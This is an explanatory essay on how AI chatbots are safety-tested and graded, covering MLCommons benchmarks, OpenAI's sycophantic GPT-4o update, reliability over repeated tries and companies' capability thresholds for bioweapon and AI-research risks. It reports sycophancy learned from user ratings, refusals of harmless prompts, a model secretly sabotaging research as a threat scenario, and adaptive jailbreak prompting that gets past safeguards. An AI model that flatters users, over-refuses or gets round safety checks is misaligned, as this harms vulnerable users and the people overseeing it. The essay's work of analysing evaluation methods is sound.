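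MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard, so a buyer who opens the detailed report would see the Poor grade. It doesn't give separate grades for users who ask directly and users who try a trick, though Ghosh and colleagues list this as a possible improvement. If a system resists direct requests but gives in to anyone who claims to be a researcher, its reported failure rate would be only half its real failure rate against such users.

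The test leaves out other conversations altogether. MLCommons limits it to one prompt and one answer, and omits hazards that emerge only over a longer exchange. It also omits expert attackers. In an exploratory study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval rewrote prompts step by step in response to a model's behavior, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that several leading models had AILuminate grades of Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against prompts designed to break its safeguards.

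### Comparing English with French

MLCommons grades each language separately, so an average can't hide a bad result in one of them. The English edition of its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades Google's small model Gemma 2 9b Very Good and Mistral Large, with a filter on its output, Good. The French edition reverses those two grades. Both editions grade Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini Good.

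The grades don't establish that Gemma is less safe in French, because the rule for choosing the reference implies a separate reference for each language. Suppose Gemma gives violating answers to 1% of prompts in both languages, while the reference does so for 2.5% in English and 1.5% in French. Gemma would then be graded Very Good in English but only Good in French. And if every system gave three times as many violating answers in French as in English, all the grades based on the reference would be the same in both languages. To compare languages, a reader needs the percentages of violating answers rather than the grades.

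French is also an easy case, because developers have plenty of French text to train on. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of earlier research, cites a study which found that models were more likely to produce unsafe content, and worse at following instructions, in languages with little training data. It cites another which found that models performed worse when people typed Indian languages in Latin letters, even when the model seemed to understand what they meant.

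Writing good prompts in these languages takes work. MLCommons let its main suppliers machine-translate prompts and have people revise the translations. For Hindi, it also paid an Indian organisation, Tattle Civic Tech, to write 2,000 prompts on hate and sex-related crimes with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists. The Hindi and Chinese versions of AILuminate are still in development.

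### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April and explained the mistake four days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

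The new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score the model on fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and OpenAI compared measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also had expert testers talk to the model but did not tell them to look for sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone, but some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

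OpenAI released the update despite these doubts because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the experts.

OpenAI had used user ratings both to train the update and to test it, which was part of the problem. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to please them and then do well in a trial that counts ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it made the trial a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had also tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial, but the harm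 seems to have come from combining them.

The decision looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Expert testers may well express vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI hasn't published how often they do. Without that figure, nobody can say how much weight the doubts deserved. The company has since promised to block releases over such doubts, even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It hasn't said how strong the doubts must be or what sycophancy score would stop a release.

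A standard safety score would probably not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy. MLCommons graded GPT-4o as Good in English on its AILuminate benchmark, but none of the benchmark's hazard categories covers flattery, so the sycophantic version could have earned the same grade.

### How many people 0.07% is

Sycophancy is most dangerous for people who are already in trouble, such as someone who believes that strangers are stealing their thoughts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of the company's users show signs of such problems. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure that Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

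| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added up. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

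If ChatGPT gave a bad answer to every message with signs of psychosis or mania, its average score over all messages would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, for example from 99.00% to 98.99%. For messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, the fall would be at most 0.05 points.

A user trial is no better at detecting such a failure. Among 10,000 randomly chosen users, about 7 would show signs of psychosis or mania and 15 would show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose 80% of users like the new version. If all 22 of those people switched from liking it to disliking it, the approval rate would drop by 0.22 percentage points, which is less than the roughly 0.4 points it moves by chance. The trial would need about 430,000 users to include 300 with signs of psychosis or mania. With a sycophantic model, the approval rate might even go up, because someone with a delusion may be glad to have it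 confirmed.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the October shares also applied then, about 350,000 weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania and 750,000 showed signs of suicidal planning. These are rough figures for the group at risk, since the update was available for only a few days and nobody knows how many of them it affected.

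The shares are uncertain. OpenAI finds these conversations with automatic detectors, and it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce a share of 0.01% from false alarms alone, as large as the estimate for psychosis and mania. The detectors also miss real cases, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially.

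### Scoring the rare conversations separately

To test how ChatGPT handles people in distress, OpenAI collected more than 1,000 conversations on each of the three subjects, choosing ones that were likely to go wrong rather than relying on ordinary traffic. It then compared an updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, with the August version. Clinicians separately compared the updated model with GPT-4o.

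| Subject | Acceptable answers, August version | Acceptable answers, updated version | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Reporting the three subjects separately is a good example of disaggregated evaluation, because the August version's 51% average would have hidden both the 27% and the 77%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use, but they can reveal a failure that an average over all messages would not.

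OpenAI also tested challenging long conversations about self-harm and suicide, and reports over 95% reliability. It gives no scores by language, age or country, although the doctors and psychologists who advise it have worked in 60 countries between them. A reader can't tell whether the 91% for self-harm and suicide also holds in Hindi or for teenagers.

The automated scores improved much more than the clinicians' ratings. For psychosis and mania, undesired answers fell by 89% (from 73% to 8%) in the automated scoring and by 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The two comparisons started from different models, which may explain the gap. But the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of answers. If every answer had one correct label and clinicians made mistakes independently, 74% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 15% of the time. The difference between 91% and 92% would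 then be too small to interpret.

### Being right on average and being right every time

OpenAI's announcement does not define its reliability figure of over 95%. If it means that 95% of long conversations contain no bad answers, one in 20 contains at least one. If it means that 95% of individual answers are acceptable, and mistakes are independent, only 36% of conversations with 20 answers would have no bad ones. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night needs every answer to be safe, which an average over individual answers doesn't measure.

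Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this difference on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. It is not a safety test, but it is one of the clearest measurements of repeated success. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and had each model answer every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, then

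chance that one try is right = c ÷ 6

chance that four tries are all right = [c × (c − 1) × (c − 2) × (c − 3)] ÷ (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

If a model gets five out of six answers right, one answer picked at random has an 83% chance of being right, but four picked at random have only a 33% chance of all being right. The researchers calculate this four-answer chance for each of the four prompts in a family and multiply the results. The family's score is therefore the chance that all 16 answers are right.

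The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but they averaged 86% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. Small gaps between models also widened, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4 points on families.

If mistakes were spread at random over all prompts, a model that scores 97% on single tries would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular prompts. Suppose two models both score 97% on single tries in a test of 400 prompts, grouped into 100 families. One always fails the same 12 prompts, each in a different family, and never fails on the other 88 families. The other fails 3% of the time on every prompt, so asking it again will usually correct a mistake. The first is safer for most users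 but fails a few of them every time. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost reliability to each pattern.

The researchers kept only prompts on which at least one model had already failed, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Human volunteers got 91% of the original prompts right on one try, which is lower than the best models, and nobody tested them on repeated tries. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a chatbot that handles only text would probably be more consistent.

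In the test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although every prompt was harmless, and these refusals lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. A safety score that counts only refusals of harmful requests can't measure this problem and may even be higher for a model that has it.

Repeating a harmful request helps the attacker. A chatbot that refuses such a request 98% of the time has a good average, but someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer if each attempt is independent.

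### The case for a single score

Despite these weaknesses, there are good arguments for publishing one number. The first is that it lets buyers compare products, which they can't do if each developer chooses its own tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) found that developers reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic choice of tests. It cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers had used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

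A fixed formula also makes it harder to advertise only the good results. Suppose a chatbot's true rate of violating answers is 2% on each of the 12 AILuminate hazards. If each hazard is tested with 1,000 prompts, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 1.3% by chance, and the company could advertise only that figure. An overall score prevents this, provided that everyone has to take part. xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA each kept a model out of the French edition of AILuminate by prohibiting the test or asking MLCommons to omit the results.

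Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied a statistical method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's full score, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%. But the full score is an average, so an estimate of it hides the same failures, and ten prompts are too few to test each of AILuminate's 12 hazards even once.

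In the same study, three separate factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A model can be strong on one and weak on another, so a single score is not enough. Stanford HAI also reports that training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A combined score can hide these losses.

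New scores still combine different qualities. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that merges five evaluations to measure how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Counting both is sensible, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. In a plain average, however, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones would tie with one that refuses 85% and answers 95%, even though a children's charity and a chemistry department would want different models.

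Companies can also train for a published score. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes a practice test that uses the same private judge as the official test and about half of the full set of prompts. Developers can use it to find and fix problems, but they can also adjust a model until it scores well with this judge. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and holds others in reserve to detect such overfitting. Its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* also advises against relying on the benchmark's grades alone.

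### Letting users choose the weights

One way to keep the convenience of a ranking is to let each user decide what counts. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this with data from LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI, and the models' ranking varied by subject. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these, often between nearly identical replies.

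The tool lets users choose which kinds of prompt matter to them and weight each one. Weighting safety scores this way could change which chatbot a buyer chooses. Suppose one chatbot gives acceptable answers to 99.5% of prompts on copyright and 92% on self-harm, and another gives 95% and 96%. With equal weights, the first is slightly ahead, at 95.8% against 95.5%. A school that gives self-harm a weight of 80% would get 93.5% for the first and 95.8% for the second.

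Jung and colleagues conclude from a trial with ten practitioners that the tool made the rankings more transparent and easier to adapt to a particular purpose. That is encouraging, but a study this small can't show that the tool helps people choose better models. LMArena's votes also measure what people like, which is the same kind of signal that misled OpenAI about its GPT-4o update. Changing the weights would therefore not have exposed the fault in that update.

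Adjustable weights weaken one of the best arguments for a single score. Any chatbot that leads on one subject will rank first if that subject gets all the weight, so a seller can look for weights that favour its product. Buyers can protect themselves by fixing their weights before they see the results, but good answers on copyright would still make up for bad ones on self-harm in the average. A school that considers 92% on self-harm unacceptable needs a separate minimum for that subject and a reason for setting it at that level.

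Small samples are a problem here too. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 400 detailed topics, with an average of about 340 votes each. Each vote involves two of the 53 models, so a user who gives all the weight to one topic is ranking each model on about 13 votes.

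## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The largest AI developers also test whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon. Many have a frontier safety framework, a company policy that names dangerous abilities and sets out stronger safeguards for models that have them. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A company needs several separate reasons to justify each capability threshold in its framework.

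### From a feared harm to a safeguard

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Pattern Labs, describes how to turn a concern into a numerical threshold. The evaluator starts with the decision that the test will inform, such as whether to release a model. The evaluator then describes the threat and a specific scenario, and identifies the abilities that would help an attacker most. Setting a threshold makes sense only after these steps.

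In one example, the feared attackers are software developers who work at a power station or similar site and know little about cybersecurity. They can already program and know the site's network, so testing a model's general programming skill would reveal little about how much danger the model adds. They don't know how to move from one computer to another on the network without setting off alarms. A possible threshold is therefore the model's ability to write code that does this and usually evades standard security software.

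The same chain for a biological weapon might look like this:

| Step | Example | Reason that the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | A small group releases a known pathogen | |
| Capability threshold | The model can guide a science graduate through production | Why a lack of such guidance is what stops these groups now |
| Test and cut-off | Plans written with the model score twice as high as plans written without it | Why better plans mean more success in a laboratory, and why the cut-off is twice |
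| Safeguard | A filter blocks dangerous requests | Why few attackers will get round the filter |

A good reason for one step does not justify the others. A company may be right that expertise is the main obstacle for terrorists and still use a test that measures something other than expertise. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a model that finds a security flaw in a piece of code. If its training data included that flaw, the model may have remembered the answer. Cutting off internet access stops it from looking up the answer, but real attackers have the internet, so the test becomes less realistic.

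They say a threshold should be convenient to measure, come with a justification for why reaching it makes the threat more likely, and be clear enough that experts who see the results agree on whether the model has crossed it. Any argument about the threshold should take place while people are designing the test, before there is a result to defend.

### How three companies word the biology threshold

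Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. The table compares these thresholds with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

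| Threshold | Who receives help | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts in developing new weapons |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
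| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Provide help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

All three companies explain the first step, from the harm to the capability, at least in outline. They believe a shortage of skill now protects the public, so they worry about a model that supplies the missing skill. Anthropic is the most specific. For CB-2, it describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, experts who number perhaps in the hundreds, and harm on the scale of Covid-19 or worse.

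None of these definitions contains a number that a test could produce. One evaluator might call a 30% improvement in novices' work significant, while another might require a doubling. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to stating a risk, because expected harm combines the chance of an event with its severity. But an evaluator would still have to decide how much expected harm counts as severe.

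The baseline also matters, because a fixed one prevents small steps from adding up unnoticed. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 compares a team with one that has only the best models of 2023. If each new model is 20% more helpful than the last, no single release looks alarming, but the tenth is about six times as helpful as the starting point.

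### Numerical cut-offs that models reached

Anthropic used numerical cut-offs in a trial described in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. People wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. From rough calculations based on its threat models, Anthropic judged that scores five times as high with the model, or above 80%, would mean significant additional risk, and that scores at most 2.8 times as high, or below 50%, would mean acceptable risk.

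People who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the score of those who worked without it. The ratio was in the acceptable range, but the score fell between the two cut-offs. Anthropic decided it could not rule out the danger and applied its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. This is a fairly good use of numerical cut-offs, because they had a stated origin and left a range of uncertainty between them, and Anthropic treated a result in that range as a reason for caution.

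A cut-off for AI research stopped being useful sooner. One of Anthropic's tests asked models to speed up a program that runs on AI chips, and the company equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of an expert's work. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 252-fold in November 2025, and three months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a special setup. Anthropic judged that its automated tests had mostly stopped being informative, rather than concluding that the model could automate its research. It relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its staff about whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

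That conclusion may well have been correct, because making one program faster is only a small part of research. But if a speedup of more than 300-fold did not show a dangerous ability, staying below that level had mainly been useful as reassurance. Staff use the model every day, so surveying them adds knowledge that the test does not provide. However, they also have a stake in the company, and an outsider cannot repeat the survey.

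Biology tests presented the same difficulty. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model reached the top scores on many tests, a problem called saturation. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low but acknowledged that this involved judgement calls. It thought the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated the next model in the series, Mythos 5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader told only that the model is "below CB-2" would probably not guess this.

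MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the September model, Mythos 5.1, points out that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it found came from a May system card and involved designing RNA sequences. Studies with human experts can measure whether a model helps on a realistic project, which a multiple-choice test can't, but they are slow and expensive, so they usually have few participants.

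### What the evidence on Mythos 5.2 leaves open

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and decided that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which participants worked on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
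| Estimated time to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, against 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Bacteriophage participants who called the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who said the same | 14 of 16 |

If a working day is eight hours, people with the model did in about two days what would otherwise have taken fifteen, so the model saves skilled people a great deal of time. But the low feasibility scores suggest that their plans would still have been hard to carry out. Anthropic also found that the model made subtle errors of judgement throughout, such as citing only loosely relevant research and overestimating how new an idea was.

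CB-2 is about replacing a world-leading specialist, and good judgement is a large part of what such a specialist provides. Anthropic's decision is therefore reasonable. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these system cards in detail, agrees with it, but he objects that nobody outside the company knows "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Nothing in the quoted results connects CB-2 to a feasibility score of 5, or to 30 working days saved.

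Mowshowitz describes the general method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks it usually leads to good decisions. He is more worried about a sudden improvement. If someone found a way round the model's poor judgement, perhaps by having a second model check its plans, the feasibility scores could rise quickly after Anthropic had finished its tests. He is not convinced that the method would reveal such a change in advance.

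Anthropic could address much of this without choosing a permanent cut-off. Before the next exercise, it could record which combination of feasibility, time saved and quality of judgement would count as crossing CB-2. If the result seemed misleading, the company could overrule its rule and explain why, and outsiders would at least know that it had done so.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Tests based on written plans rely on the assumption that a better plan leads to more success in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues measured practical success directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus from genetic material.

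| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial's main result was that language models made no significant difference. But the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial had little power to detect one. Within the usual margin of error, the models could have nearly doubled the share of novices who completed the core tasks.

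The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on cell culture, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The headline result therefore hides some weak evidence of benefit, but citing only the cell culture result would overstate that evidence because it was the best of the five.

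The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025. It also casts doubt on whether higher scores for written plans translate directly into practical success, since Opus 4 had raised those scores about 2.5-fold in an earlier study. The two studies used different tasks and people, so the comparison is rough. Models have improved a lot since then, so a company can't use the trial to show that a model from late 2026 is safe.

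### When AI speeds up AI research

If a company's models did most of the work of building better ones, the company could lose control of the pace of development, and every other danger might then arrive sooner. Anthropic has a numerical threshold for automated AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

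Anthropic defines "double" as two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose that, in an ordinary year, developers use three times as much computing power as before and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the year's gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because experiments also need time and computing power.

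The company must compare the current pace with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Using both comparisons makes the threshold harder to reach, but it also prevents one slow year from making normal progress look dramatic.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it found that the model was not close to replacing its research staff and had not caused the acceleration the threshold requires. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told prospective investors it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, states that this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

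Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research. Anthropic's policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. This is sensible because safeguards take time to build, but it makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check, since they can't inspect a forecast about models they have never used.

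Mowshowitz rejects the finding for Mythos 5.2. He cites an estimate from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. If these figures describe the overall rate of progress, a 1.9-times speedup would raise the ninefold annual gain to about 65-fold, just short of 81-fold, and a 3-times speedup would raise it to 729-fold.

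An estimate of 1.9 with an upper end of 3 gives little reason to treat the threshold as far off. But METR's figure may measure something narrower than overall progress, and it describes the company's research as a whole rather than Mythos 5.2's contribution. This evidence fits the company-wide finding better than the system card's finding.

The distinction affects when Anthropic must get an outside review. Its policy requires one when a risk report, a regular assessment of all its main models, covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. A model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that that model itself crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A finding based on future models might therefore not trigger the review, although the company may commission one anyway.

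### Half the time or four times in five

METR is better known for a measure called the time horizon, which could also serve as a cut-off. It gives models tasks that skilled people have already completed and fits a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. In a simplified form,

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ]

where t is the time that a task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k determines how steeply success falls. The value h is the 50% time horizon.

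Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks of that length. Its 80% horizon was roughly a fifth as long. Current models can complete far longer tasks, but the horizon still depends heavily on the chosen success rate.

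METR prefers a 50% success level because the estimate then depends less on any single task. At a very high success level, one extra failure on a short task can change the estimate a lot. This is a good, documented reason to use 50% for comparing models, but not for treating 50% as the point where a model becomes dangerous.

The right success level depends on the threat. A criminal who can attack a thousand companies needs to succeed only occasionally, so even the 50% horizon may be too strict a measure of danger. A model that secretly sabotages its developer's research might have only one chance before somebody notices, so a higher success level may be appropriate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, k is about 0.86, and the 99% horizon on the same curve is about one two-hundredth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 50 minutes would then be 99% reliable only on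 tasks of about 15 seconds. That figure extrapolates far beyond what the tests can measure well, but it shows why a cut-off in hours means little without a success level and a reason for choosing it.

### Why a safeguard is enough

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer also has to show that the safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic's safeguards for known biological weapons include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), checks on who may have unrestricted access, and rewards for outsiders who find ways round the blocks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has the strong safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos.

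A classifier also has its own operating threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026, Anthropic made an earlier Fable model block about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms. The company still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

False alarms do harm if they keep scientists from useful research, so reducing them is a legitimate reason for the change. But the 85% figure doesn't show that the change was safe. Suppose the old setting blocked 10,000 requests a day, 20 of them dangerous, and the new setting would block 1,500. Those 1,500 could include all 20 dangerous requests or none of them, and the reduction would be 85% either way. To judge the change, a reader needs to know what share of dangerous requests each setting stops.

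Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* sets a more specific goal for testing these classifiers, which is to build an internal method that finds at least as many serious weaknesses as all the participants in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic's stated reason is that it may need to stop attackers who are more sophisticated than the people it can recruit for testing. It reported meeting the goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with programmes that ran from April to September.

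This target is clear and has a date, a comparison and a reason. But it measures how well Anthropic can find vulnerabilities, not how many remain. A government laboratory could still find one that both the automated system and the outside testers had missed.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined all twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion, with supporting quotations and suggested improvements.

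Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
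| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The median company could therefore triple its score by copying practices that other companies already have. This answers the complaint that the standard is impossible to meet, at least for scores up to 54%. The risk analysis score is the hardest to raise this way, probably because the science is least mature there.

In this assessment, an ideal framework pairs each measure of danger with a measure of how well the safeguards work, and explains why meeting the safeguard measure keeps the remaining risk below a stated limit. The companies mostly don't explain this. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies may therefore be unable to show that their thresholds and safeguards suit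 the danger. Many frameworks also promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

The overall scores are averages, and Anthropic's 34% combines 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk with less than 25% for defining acceptable risk. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by SaferAI's own Siméon Campos and others, and a different group might have weighted them differently. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write down, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company is managing only 18% of its risk.

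### The case for judgement and the case for stated risk

Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore asks developers to make "a strong case for safety" and lets them choose the evidence. Its experience with saturated tests supports this approach. If the company had treated the 300-fold speed-up as binding, it would have had to apply costly safeguards because of a result its researchers considered uninformative. A fixed test can also understate the risk if a model gains a dangerous ability that the test does not cover.

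Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should ultimately judge the arguments. Until they do, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether its own argument is strong. Gekker and colleagues advise setting the threshold before testing, which would limit the company's discretion while still allowing the tests to change over time.

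In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that companies should not decide how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk that people accept in everyday life.

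Their paper is mainly about military AI, but the argument also applies to biological weapons. If a threshold were stated as a level of risk, readers could see the basis for the cut-off. Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The total chance is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If the public will accept a total chance of 1 in 2,000 a year, a model may make each group up to five times as likely to succeed. With 20 groups, the same limit allows a model to make each group only 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

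The best objection to risk thresholds is that nobody knows the true number of groups or their chances. Gekker and colleagues prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds because experts can agree more easily on what a model can do than on how likely a catastrophe is. But a company that picks a cut-off of five times has made some assumption about the number of groups and their chances, even if it hasn't written it down. It can state that assumption and still use a capability test for daily decisions.

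It also matters whether a limit applies to average risk or to single large events. A pandemic that killed 20 million of the world's 8 billion people would kill 2,500 per million. Starr's upper limit would allow a 4% chance of such a pandemic every year, because that averages 100 deaths per million. Few people would accept one every 25 years on average. Risk analysts therefore also limit the chance of a single event that kills many people, and a threshold for biological weapons would need this kind of limit.

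### Whether a threshold still binds when models reach it

Anthropic's framework used to contain a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

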